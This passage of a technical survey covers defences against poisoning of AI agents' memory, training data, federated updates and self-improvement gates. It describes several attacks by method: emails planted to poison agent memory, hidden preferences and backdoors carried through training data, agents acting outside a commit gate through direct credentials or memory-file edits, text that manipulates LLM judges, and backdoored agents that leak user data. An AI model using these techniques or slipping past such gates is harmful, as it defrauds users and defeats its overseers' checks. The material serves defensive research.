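All six models ended at 86% because of how Motwani built the workload. It had 105 requests and 15 legitimate facts from outside, and each fact required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it. The user was therefore involved in 15 of the 105 requests, or 14%. After each exchange, the runtime stored the fact as the user's own statement and didn't ask again, so the number of exchanges depends on how many outside facts an agent needs, not how often it needs them. If the same 15 facts had served 1,000 requests, the user would have been involved in only 1.5% of them.

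Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku saw the label and asked the user for the detail. Llama never asked, so the runtime asked the user for confirmation about 10 times per 100 tasks. Confirming is probably less work than answering an open question, since the prompt already shows the value and its source. If requests completed after a confirmation also count, Llama got 96% right under enforcement. Untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions, so some facts were gone by the time they were needed.

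Even without any defence, some models were so cautious that they failed to save useful information. Haiku saved three of the eight genuine payout accounts in the outside documents, and GPT-6 Luna saved none. An agent that won't save a supplier's bank details is hard to poison with a false account number, but someone has to look up the real one each time.

Other defences have prevented far more legitimate actions. Motwani, Cerruti and colleagues reported in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) that filtering memories by source cut unauthorised actions but also reduced legitimate ones from 93% to 53%. A filter that removes a memory gives the user nothing to confirm, which may explain part of the difference.

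### Why merging makes the user's own words untrusted

Careful models did worse with labels alone than with enforcement because of consolidation, in which the agent merged its entries on the same topic every five sessions. The merged entry kept the newest value, but took the lowest trust level and the earliest expiry date of the originals. For example, if the user states a supplier's account number and an email about the same account arrives later, merging leaves a single untrusted entry that will soon expire, even if the email gave the same number.

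When the user next wants to pay the supplier, a model that follows the labels must get the number from them again. The next merge then combines the user's answer with another untrusted entry, and the user has to supply the number once more. For Sonnet, 55 of 130 exchanges with the user were about a detail the user had already given, compared with 80 of 155 for Gemini and 54 of 129 for Haiku.

An attacker can make this worse by sending an email that causes the agent to lose something the user said, even if the agent never accepts the email's claims or follows its instructions. In runs with planted items, the detail Sonnet needed was missing in 12% of requests with labels alone and 2% with enforcement.

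When the parts of a merged entry can no longer be separated, the safe choice is to give the entry the lowest trust level of its parts, but merging them was a mistake. Under enforcement, Motwani's runtime kept trusted and untrusted entries apart, which stopped the repeated questions. PPMF's claim-by-claim rule also preserves the distinction.

Motwani also cites a much larger loss, reported by Zhan and colleagues in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026). When they gave each consolidated memory the most restrictive label among its sources, the agents completed only about 5% of their tasks. In the same paper, labels in the prompt cut unauthorised actions from about half of cases to a few percent across seven models.

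Source labels also helped remove planted items from memory. At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that had carried a planted item. Without labels, between 67% and 93% of the saved planted items remained, depending on the model, because the agent's notes didn't list their source documents. With labels, none remained. The retraction may also have removed legitimate facts, since the runtime attached a document's label to everything the model wrote after reading it in the same session. Motwani did not measure this loss.

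### Attackers who adapt

Motwani's planted texts were fixed templates, so a more persistent attacker would probably do better against agents that had no defence or only saw labels. The enforced rules don't depend on how a text is worded. But Motwani notes that researchers have adapted their attacks to break earlier prompt-injection defences with reported attack success rates near zero.

The other studies tested parts of this problem. Louck included an attacker who knew the defence and added phrases such as "[Finance-verified]" to the planted text. These attacks failed because the runtime checked the channel and ignored the phrase. This test is useful but easy to pass. Ouyang and Hou's attacks on their own system went further and succeeded against its default settings. Jiang and colleagues simulated attackers who adapted to their voting rules, but nobody searched for texts that would deceive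 the models at the gate.

MemoryDojo, a benchmark from November 2026, has more realistic tasks that run over several sessions and use five kinds of memory. Motwani describes it as a better testing ground than the synthetic office, but its developers did not evaluate any defences. None of these studies combined enforced labels, an attacker who adapts to those labels, and real people answering the questions.

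How users answer the agent's questions may matter most. Motwani's simulated user answered every question immediately and correctly, but a real finance manager, asked for a supplier's account number, might search the inbox and copy it from a fraudster's email. The runtime would then store the fraudster's number as the manager's own statement, with full authority and no expiry date.

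## Filtering training data and limiting each source's influence

A model's weights don't carry labels like those an agent's runtime can attach to notes in its memory, so developers have to act before or during training. They can remove bad examples or limit how much any one example or source can change the model.

### Testing what each example does

Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the spam filter SpamBayes in 2008, also proposed an early defence called *reject on negative impact*. The operator trains the filter on a set of emails T, trains it again with one new email x added, and compares its accuracy A on some other emails:

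$$\Delta(x) = A(T \cup \{x\}) - A(T)$$

If accuracy falls by more than a chosen amount, the operator leaves x out. A dictionary email should fail this test. Spam stuffed with a competitor's name is harder to catch, because accuracy won't fall unless the test emails include mail about that competitor.

Nelson and colleagues also tried using the training data to set the score at which the filter classifies a message as spam, instead of fixing it in advance. This can help when an attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam. Each of the two defences stopped some of the attacks.

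SpamBayes learns by counting words, so retraining it is quick. The same test on a language model would take a training run for every document and would reveal little. In the experiments where 250 documents installed a backdoor, removing one would have left 249, and adding one to a clean collection would probably have had no effect. A developer could test a supplier's whole dataset at once, but would still have to know which behaviour to look for.

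### Outliers and model judges

*Outlier removal* doesn't require retraining. The developer converts each example into a list of numbers and discards the examples whose numbers are far from the rest. This works if the poison is both rare and unusual, but it also discards clean examples that are rare and unusual, such as text in a minority dialect. Pawlak and colleagues point out that most standard filters assume only a small fraction of the data is poisoned. When one supplier provides all the data for a task, the poison can be the majority, and the clean examples would then be the outliers.

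A third kind of filter is a language model that reads each example and judges whether it is suspicious. The model can recognise harmful or out-of-place content even if it is common in the dataset. However, it can judge an example only by its content, which may not be unusual.

Draganov and colleagues checked that such filters work on older attacks. On a dataset with a backdoor triggered by an odd word, a language-model judge and a filter for unusual word frequencies each removed every poisoned example. In another test, harmless-looking answers to 1,035 multiple-choice questions carried a hidden code. A judge that had the codebook removed all of these answers and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

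### A preference that survived filtering

The same filters failed against Draganov and colleagues' own attack, Phantom Transfer (first described in February 2026 and later revised). It builds on *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model that favoured owls write number sequences, and a second model trained on them came to favour owls too. This happened only when the two models started from the same base model or from ones that behaved alike, so an attacker would need to know which model the victim was training. Nature Asia reports that the mechanism is still unclear and that the traits tested were simple.

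Phantom Transfer works between different families of models, and its data look like ordinary short answers to everyday requests. A model with a hidden preference wrote the answers, and the researchers discarded any that hinted at the preference. They trained other models on the rest and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite things. The table shows how often two of these models named the target of the preference, in percent. In the comparison columns, the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. The judge was a language model that had been given the target and a description of how the attack worked. For paraphrasing, another model reworded every answer.

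| Target | GPT-4.1, comparison | GPT-4.1, judge | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, comparison | GPT-4.1 Mini, judge | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 52 |

Models trained on clean data almost never named these targets. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing, which cut GPT-4.1 Mini's preference for Reagan by more than two thirds. With 50 questions per figure, differences of about 10 points could be due to chance.

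The paper lists 11 defences, though one appears to be the random removal in the comparison columns. Four others looked for outliers in numerical representations of the examples. The one with the most generous assumptions was a classifier the researchers had trained on samples of the actual poison. It eliminated the preference for Stalin but not the other three.

The judge and the word-frequency filter flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same as their false-alarm rates on clean data. Even the examples that the judge removed contained little evidence of poisoning. One, from the dataset that favoured the United Kingdom, was a list of things people forget to buy for a party. It included "bin liners", but any British writer might have produced the same list. Paraphrasing replaced "bin liners" with "trash bags", but the preference for the United Kingdom remained.

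Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn subtle associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, and that the answers carry many such associations. A rough calculation shows why a filter would miss them. If each answer is 0.1% more likely to come from a biased writer than from a neutral one, a single answer is almost no evidence of bias, but 10,000 independent answers multiply the odds that the writer is biased by 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. Training can accumulate signals too weak to justify removing any one example.

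Reading a text may also be a poor way to predict what a model will learn from it. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards the target while it wrote, its text openly praised the target, but training on that text usually transferred the preference less well.

### The conditions of the test, and what audits caught

In most of these datasets, every example was poisoned. This favoured an attack that depends on the proportion of poisoned examples, and it disadvantaged the outlier filters, because there were no clean examples to compare the poisoned ones with. The experiment is therefore a fair model of a supplier who sells a whole dataset, but not of a stranger who gets a few documents into one.

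The judge and paraphrasing also failed in a test where only half of 50,000 examples were poisoned. The researchers had planted a backdoor that made the model show a preference for Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. They did not test whether human reviewers could spot any of the poisoned examples, and they studied only fine-tuning towards short answers.

Checking the trained model was more successful. Auditors asked it questions, such as what its favourite thing was, and a second model judged whether anything seemed wrong. The second model raised an alarm in 100% of evaluations of models with the ordinary preference and in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. That false-alarm rate is a serious problem if poisoning is rare. If one model in 100 were poisoned and a developer evaluated each one only once, about 30 of every 31 alarms would be false.

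Petri, a tool in which one model questions another at length, gave the poisoned models about the same scores as clean ones. It may have missed the preference, or the preference may rarely have affected the conversations. Direct questions were also much less effective on models with the backdoor, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has little reason to mention it.

### From the mean to the median

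The second kind of defence limits each source's influence, so nobody has to recognise the poison. Suppose seven people each send an update to a shared model, and their values for one weight are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 100. The mean is 15.1, although six of the values are close to 1. The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is 1.0. If the seventh person sends a million instead of 100, the mean rises to about 142,858 and the median stays at 1.0.

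A *trimmed mean* can also limit the damage. It drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.04 here. *Clipping* reduces any value above a limit to that limit. With a limit of 1.5, the mean would be 1.07. *Differential privacy*, a method meant to hide any one person's data, also limits what each participant can contribute. *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) notes that this keeps the shared model from fitting any individual update too closely.

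These methods are common in *federated learning*, where participants such as phones or hospitals train copies of a model on their own data. They send only the new weights or the changes to a server, which combines them into a new shared model. The server can't filter the training data because it never receives it. One of these methods, the coordinate-wise median, takes the median of each weight separately across participants.

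*Krum* instead selects one participant's entire set of weights. If n participants take part and up to m may be malicious, it chooses the set p_i that minimises

$$\sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert^2$$

where N(i) contains the n − m − 2 sets closest to p_i. A set far from all the others will have a high total, so Krum won't choose it.

### Small shifts in many weights

All of these rules are good at stopping an attacker who sends an extreme value such as 100. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) studied attackers who stay close to the honest values and all push in the same direction. Suppose an attacker controls 24 of 50 participants. If all 24 send the same slightly high value and two honest participants happen to send higher ones, the attacker's value becomes the median.

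Baruch and colleagues calculate that the attacker can go up to 1.75 standard deviations above the average, where the standard deviation measures how far honest values typically spread. Their calculation treats all 50 values as honest, but only 26 are, which lowers the figure to about 1.4. Both figures exceed the shift of one standard deviation that was sometimes enough to control the training in their experiments.

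Krum has a different weakness. A model has so many weights that every honest participant's values will be far from the average on some of them. A malicious set of values that is slightly off on every weight can be closer to the centre overall, so Krum selects it. An attacker controlling 20% of participants cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50% this way. The attack could also plant backdoors without reducing accuracy.

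A change of 0.01 in each of a million weights has a length of 10 (0.01 times the square root of a million), although no single change looks unusual. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes this problem and adds that it gets worse when participants have different kinds of data. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly people, their honest updates will differ widely, so an attacker's update can deviate further without standing out. Stricter limits would then exclude some honest hospitals.

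Some aggregation rules resist coordinated attackers better than others. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a forecasting model with six participants, two of them malicious. The forecasting error was 84.0 with the trimmed mean, 37.3 with the median and 20.8 with Krum. With only four participants, two of them still malicious, the trimmed mean and the median performed as badly as no defence. Krum also cut the success of a backdoor about fifteenfold, but its results against untargeted attacks varied a lot from run to run, possibly because it uses only one participant's update in each round.

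### A limit for every learning method

However a learner combines its examples, there is a limit to how much malicious data it can tolerate. Kearns and Li proved that a classifier can reach an error rate of ε only if the malicious share η of its training examples satisfies

$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error rate of 5%, this is about 4.8%.

A simplified version of their proof uses two possible rules for sorting mail, which disagree about one kind of email that makes up 5% of honest mail. Out of 100 honest examples, five show how the true rule classifies that kind. The attacker adds five more with the opposite label. The learner would have the same data if the other rule were true and the attacker had done the reverse, so it can't determine which rule is right and risks being wrong about that 5% of mail. The attacker supplied five of the 105 examples, or 4.8%. Collecting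 more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same, and *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* confirms that the limit holds for any sample size.

The limit applies to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives an efficient method that can randomize its answers and halves the error to ½ · η/(1 − η), the best any learner can do. In the example, the classifier would toss a coin for each disputed email and misclassify about 2.5% of all mail.

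None of this rules out backdoors. The error rate is an average over ordinary inputs, and Kearns and Li note that a learner can in effect ignore extremely unlikely examples because they contribute almost nothing to it. Inputs that contain an attacker's trigger are unlikely in this sense. If one ordinary input in a million contains the trigger, a model that gets all of those inputs wrong has an error rate only 0.0001 percentage points higher. The model could easily meet a 5% error target and still have a working backdoor.

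Keeping the malicious share below 4.8% doesn't prevent this, since the 250 documents were a far smaller share. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) makes a similar criticism of the classic work, which covers attackers who want to raise the overall error rate but not those who want to cause a mistake on a particular input.

### Certificates from a vote

A *certificate* is a guarantee about a single input. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) produces one by dividing the training examples into separate shares, training a model on each, and letting the models vote. An added or removed example changes only one share, so it can change at most one vote.

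Suppose 1,000 models vote on an email. 620 call it legitimate, 300 call it spam and 80 call it something else. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After 159 such changes, the result is 461 to 459 and the winner is the same. One more would produce a tie. In general, if the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the number of poisoned examples that can't change the result is

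$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

if ties go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, and the new version may belong to a different share. The guarantee therefore covers 159 additions or 79 alterations.

Levine and Feizi use each example's own content to determine which share of the data it goes into. If the developer instead assigned examples to shares in rotation, inserting one would move all the later ones into different shares and could change every model. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples and fix the random choices made in training, so that a model whose share hasn't changed comes out exactly the same.

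The guarantee can cover backdoors too, because only models whose shares contain poison can learn the trigger, and the others vote as they would have anyway. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the necessary assumption that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. If 900 of 1,000 clean models would vote correctly on an input containing the trigger and 50 would vote for the attacker's answer, 250 poisoned examples could not reverse the result, but they might reverse a vote of 620 to 300.

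The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. For handwritten digits, which are easy to learn, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed examples. For small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the figure was nine, and for German traffic signs it was 20. Harder tasks need more data per model, so fewer models vote, and the number of changes the guarantee covers can never exceed half the number of models.

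*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so a better method may not improve on it by much.

Defenders can do better against a weaker attacker who can change only the labels. Each model can then safely train on all the images, as long as it uses only its own share of the labels. This raised the guarantee to more than 600 changed labels for digits and more than 300 for the photographs. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also takes into account how the individual models work, instead of assuming that a single wrong label can always change a model's vote.

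### Partition voting for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and changing one token can change everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token before any of them continues. Their method certifies either that the text won't change or that an attacker can't make the models produce a particular harmful output. The second guarantee is often more useful, because many changes in wording are harmless.

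Their largest test used 50,000 examples of an agent choosing among software tools. They divided the examples into 500 shares of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would reduce the time but require much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made the vote about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54%, and the minimum number of examples an attacker would have to change for the median request fell to 163.

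The results were weaker for training on human preferences, with 20 voting models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The basic method could guarantee only about the first six tokens of a response against one poisoned example, and less than one token on average against nine. A more elaborate vote raised these figures to about eight tokens and one token, respectively.

Voting can help even where there is no guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker used an attack from PoisonBench to poison 10% of the preference data, which is far more than a vote among 20 models could ever be certified to withstand. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 49% of the time, and voting reduced this to 6%. Perhaps each of the 20 models learned the planted behaviour slightly differently, so they rarely agreed on it.

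The guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in every one of them and could make them all vote for the attacker's output. Partitioning the pretraining data as well would leave much less text for each model. If a developer split the training text of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model into 1,000 shares, each share would be enough for a model with only 13 million parameters, at the same ratio of text to parameters. A vote among 1,000 such models would be hard to poison, but they would be far too weak to replace the original.

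### Limiting sources instead of examples

A guarantee against 249 bad examples is little use if one supplier provides 10,000. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, therefore limit each source instead. They fine-tune a separate model on each supplier's data, have these models jointly write new answers to all the training questions, and train a fresh model on those answers. Under their simplest rule, the probability of each next token is proportional to the lowest probability any of the models gives it:

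$$p(v) \propto \min_i\, p_i(v)$$

Another rule changes the original model's behaviour only where all the fine-tuned models move it in the same direction. Suppose the original model answers "panda" 2% of the time. If fine-tuning on one supplier's data raises this to 40% and fine-tuning on another's leaves it at 2%, the rule keeps the rate at roughly 2%.

Narang and colleagues tested this on subliminal learning, which is the basis of Phantom Transfer. Both suppliers' data taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but one set also carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles. The final model added the joke 86% of the time, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the original model's. The method did not require identifying the examples that carried the preference. They did not test it on Phantom Transfer itself.

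They also trained four models to recognise what a user was asking for, and trained some of them on harmful medical advice as well. Even when three of the four had learned the harmful advice, the final model gave it in at most 5% of its medical answers, because the fourth model's disagreement was enough to suppress it. The final model still recognised requests correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 66% before training.

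Requiring every source to agree can also remove useful behaviour. When one of four suppliers left out the jokes, the combined models stopped adding them altogether. Accepting agreement among any three brought the jokes back in 104 of 128 answers. But in the medical test, when three models had learned the bad advice, the same three-source rule produced 36 bad answers out of 80. Either rule would lose knowledge that only one specialist supplier has.

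Training one model per supplier takes more compute than training on the combined data. But users run only the final model, which takes much less compute than a vote among 500 models. Unlike partition voting, this method offers no guarantee. It also fails if one attacker poses as several suppliers, and Narang and colleagues have not tested it against suppliers who know the rule and adapt their data to it. A developer who buys from four vendors would need to find out whether any of them resell the same data.

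## Automated tests that accept or reject proposed updates

A developer who can't recognise poisoned data can still examine the change it produces before it takes effect. This requires the software to treat every update as a proposal until a gate accepts it.

### Separating proposals from commits

In this pattern, the learner may suggest any change, but only a separate component can commit it, as in Clark and Wilson's model. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) applies the pattern to company agents that may work on one task for hours.

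The gate must be the only way to make a change. In one of Salas's tests, a gate committed 18 actions, and an independent log in the outside system recorded the same 18. When the agents' side also had direct credentials for the outside system, that log recorded 26 actions, but the gate's own records still listed 18 and looked complete. Comparing the two logs revealed all eight extra actions within 0.13 seconds, but only after they had happened. An agent that can edit its own memory files can bypass a gate in the same way, even if its official memory tool goes through the gate.

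The proposer must also be unable to change the gate, including its tests, thresholds and reference data. Otherwise an agent could propose a harmless-looking edit that removes a test, then propose a change the test would have blocked. Clark and Wilson's principle of separation of duties forbids giving the proposer this control for the same reason.

Finally, the gate must check each proposal against the current state. Suppose an agent starts preparing a payment at nine, the finance manager freezes the supplier's account at ten, and the agent finishes at eleven. The payment was allowed when the agent began but no longer is. In Salas's scheme, each proposal lists the policies, facts, models and tools it relied on, and the gate compares these with the current versions at the moment of commitment. If a relevant one has changed, the gate rejects the proposal and the agent starts again from current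 information. Unrelated changes don't cause a rejection. The check and the commitment are one indivisible step, so nothing can change between them. Databases have long used a similar technique called optimistic concurrency control.

The rule worked in Salas's small local test. When the company withdrew a model, the gate rejected eight tasks that had used it, then accepted each one with a replacement. Eight unaffected tasks went ahead unchanged. But the gate can compare only the dependencies that a proposal lists, and it enforces only the rules someone has written. Checking that information is up to date also doesn't show that it is trustworthy, since an email from a fraudster can be current.

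### Why no gate can be right about every update

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an automatic gate could be both *sound*, accepting only genuine improvements, and *complete*, accepting all of them. The paper treats the current agent p and the proposed agent q as programs. The gate V(p, q) must always finish and return 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). The measure of true quality, J, can be very simple. For example, J(p) can be 1 if p eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input and 0 if it doesn't.

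No gate can be both. Take a current agent p with a score of 0, and let q be a program that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

$$\text{output of } q = 1 - V(p,q)$$

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can run the gate on its own code, as q does. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is classical, and the proof assistant Lean has checked their main theorems.

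Randomizing the gate doesn't help. If a randomized gate gave the right answer at least two thirds of the time on every input, a deterministic program could try all its possible random choices and take the majority verdict, which would give the perfect gate that the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and an attacker who can see which proposals the gate accepts can gradually learn to predict its decisions.

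Safety requires only soundness, which is easy to achieve on its own because a gate that rejects everything is sound. A more useful gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a simple program can check. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, proposed in 2003, works this way. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements. That may be acceptable for a payment system, where missing an improvement causes some inconvenience but a bad update could lose a month's payments.

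The theorem concerns quality, which depends on everything a program might ever do. Checking whether the finance manager approved a new account number is much easier, because ordinary code can look up the answer in a record. The difficulty returns when an approved update might also do something else. For example, a training run that a developer ordered might also introduce a backdoor.

### How test scores can rise while quality falls

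The impossibility result doesn't apply if the gate only has to judge what it can measure. A gate that runs a fixed number of candidates for at most T steps each can test them all and find one that improves the measured score, if there is one. The trick with q fails because q would have to run the entire gate within T steps, and the gate takes longer than that.

But the test score can rise while true quality falls. Moser and colleagues construct an agent that solves all of its tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit. With ten tasks, its test score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the agent fast on one task and wrong on another. After one update the scores are 1 and 9, and after five they are both 5. The gate accepts every update because each one raises the test score, and the agent loses half its ability without any attacker. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally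 repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast quality could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

Chance can have a similar effect. Agents that rewrite their own prompts or skills commonly keep an edit if it raises the average score on a small test set. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) had small language models revise their prompts and tested every revision on the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, this rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of the accepted edits, depending on the model, did not help. The weakest model ended up 4.9 percentage points less accurate than when it started.

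PACE replaces the average with a bet. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. It starts with a stake E of 1 and updates it after each remaining problem:

$$E \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1.5\,E & \text{if only the new version is right} \\ 0.5\,E & \text{if only the old version is right} \end{cases}$$

The gate accepts the edit once E reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer mixed record. An edit that is no better than the old version has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test continues. With this gate, the agents accepted less than one edit per run.

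The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so an attacker who could submit 100 useless edits might get about five accepted. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this by giving each new edit a smaller share of a fixed error allowance, but it doesn't prove that the limit holds when the proposer exploits the gate's weaknesses.

An update can also raise the average score while breaking tasks that the system used to solve. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, studied SkillOpt's gate, which accepts any edit to an agent's skill that raises the average. Across four models and five benchmarks, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks that the old skill had solved. SAGE counts wins and losses task by task and accepts an edit only if chance is unlikely to explain the wins. If wins and losses count equally, an edit with eight wins and no losses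 passes, because chance alone would produce that result once in 256 times. An edit with five wins and three losses fails, because chance would produce a result at least that good 36% of the time. SAGE reduced the share of broken tasks to between 0% and 5.1%, and final scores rose by 8.7 points on average.

Both gates protect against chance errors, but neither study tested its gate against an attacker. A poisoned edit that improves performance on ordinary tasks and causes misbehavior only after a trigger would show wins and no losses. Luo and colleagues had already got a backdoor past SkillOpt's original test, and SAGE's stricter counting wouldn't stop a backdoor combined with a large enough real improvement.

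### Properties that a program can check exactly

Some requirements are narrow enough for a program to check with certainty. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language models plan when to charge and discharge a battery. A trusted program simulates each proposed step and rejects any that would break a fixed limit. If the model proposes no acceptable step, a slower conventional solver chooses the next one.

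One 12-billion-parameter model broke the limits in 98% of trials when its plans went straight to the simulated battery, and in none when they went through the checker. The researchers also tested an attacker that knew exactly how the checker worked and planned every step to cause a violation. It caused no violations, but it slowed the system down because the system fell back on the slow solver at every step.

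Zhou and colleagues use a learned estimate of future costs to judge how good a permitted plan is. A poor estimate makes the battery more expensive to run, but it can't lead to a violation because the checker never uses it. They also show why such an estimate shouldn't replace the checker. Suppose an action must score at least 100 to be safe, and the estimate can be off by 5. An unsafe action with a true score of 98 might then be estimated at 101 and accepted, and an attacker can search for such actions. Requiring an estimated score of 105 would prevent this only if the error never exceeds 5, and it would also block some safe actions.

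Ordinary code can check that an update to the supplier's account changes only one field, that the new number matches the one in the log of a phone call, and that the employee named in the log is entitled to approve the change. It cannot check whether a summary of the supplier's email is fair. A company can therefore strengthen its gates by allowing fewer kinds of update, for example by having the agent fill in a form instead of rewriting a page of notes. Like the battery checker, these gates still guarantee only what someone has specified.

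### Measuring a language model as a gate

Developers often use a language model to accept or reject updates that no fixed rule can judge. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) examined one such gate on their own company's platform, which improves agents using records of the agents' work. Before the platform fine-tuned a model, a language model scored the variety of the training examples from 0 to 1. It was supposed to give a low score if a few starting tasks supplied most of the examples.

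With three starting tasks, the gate returned a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or 83% of them. Wang and Qi then deleted every mention of the imbalance from the gate's input to test whether it used this information, and the score was still 0.250. Nothing reported an error, and the platform treated the gate as working because it always produced a score.

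With six starting tasks, the same gate's average score did fall as the imbalance grew, from 0.94 to 0.37. In all, 9 of the 37 configurations did not respond to the imbalance at all, and all 9 used the smallest of the three models tested. Developers therefore have to repeat the deletion test whenever they change the model, prompt or request format. Wang and Qi also recommend checking that the settings a gate relies on are applied. Their company's gateway, for instance, had been silently dropping the requirement for a fixed output format.

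Rewording the instruction as a numeric rule fixed the fault. The new wording required the gate to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half the examples, and it did so in 30 of 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the original wording. But the input already stated the share as a number, so a line of ordinary code could have made the same comparison and applied the limit every time.

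Wang and Qi then measured how well a language model judged 80 attempts by an airline customer service agent, using mainly a check of the final database as the right answer. If a and d are the numbers of correct acceptances and rejections, and b and c the numbers of wrong ones, the gate's strength is

$$\sigma = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}$$

Of 80 attempts, the model correctly accepted 30 and correctly rejected 38. It wrongly accepted 4 and wrongly rejected 8. These counts give a strength of 0.70. A perfect gate scores 1, and a gate that accepts everything scores 0, even though it would have been right about 38 of these attempts.

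The gate wrongly accepted four of 42 failed attempts, all from repeated runs of a single task. Because of this, Wang and Qi calculate that the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as about 37%. They studied ordinary mistakes, not attacks. Repeatable errors are more useful to an attacker than random ones, since a bad update that has passed the gate once will probably pass again.

### When the gate reads the attacker's text

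A gate that reads a proposed memory or skill may be reading text the attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to influence the gate as well as the agent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on five models that were scoring text. The most effective attack, which searched for wording that worked on the particular model, succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts. Other attacks changed the verdict through content and context alone, without any command, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss them.

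*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes JudgeDeceiver, an automated search for text that makes a model choose the attacker's answer wherever that answer appears in a list. The search also favours text that reads naturally. Three detection methods missed between 40% and 100% of the planted text.

The safest remedy is to keep the attacker's text away from the gate. For a new account number, the gate needs only the old value, the new value, the source label and any record of a phone call. The attacker still chooses the number, but a number leaves little room for persuasion. This doesn't work for a skill, because the gate has to read the proposed steps to judge them. Several different models could vote on the skill, which should help if a text that persuades one model doesn't persuade the rest. The gate's instructions also need protection, since *Evaluating and Improving the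 Robustness of Large Language Models* found attacks through the system prompt considerably more effective than attacks through the material under review.

### Testing for a backdoor with an unknown trigger

A *regression test* repeats old tasks after an update to see whether anything has got worse. It can detect a backdoor only if a test input sets the backdoor off. If a share f of ordinary inputs contain the trigger, the chance that N randomly chosen tests include at least one is

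$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If a trigger occurs in one input in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it. If it never occurs naturally, more tests of the same kind don't help. Guessing the trigger is hopeless too. One of the small models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 6 billion billion four-token phrases.

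*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents with a backdoor that made them leak users' data but lowered their scores on a standard benchmark by less than 1%. With two-word triggers, the backdoor also went off by mistake on 0.2% to 0.3% of ordinary queries. A developer could catch these accidental leaks by checking where every tool call sends data, but a test that only grades the answers would probably miss them.

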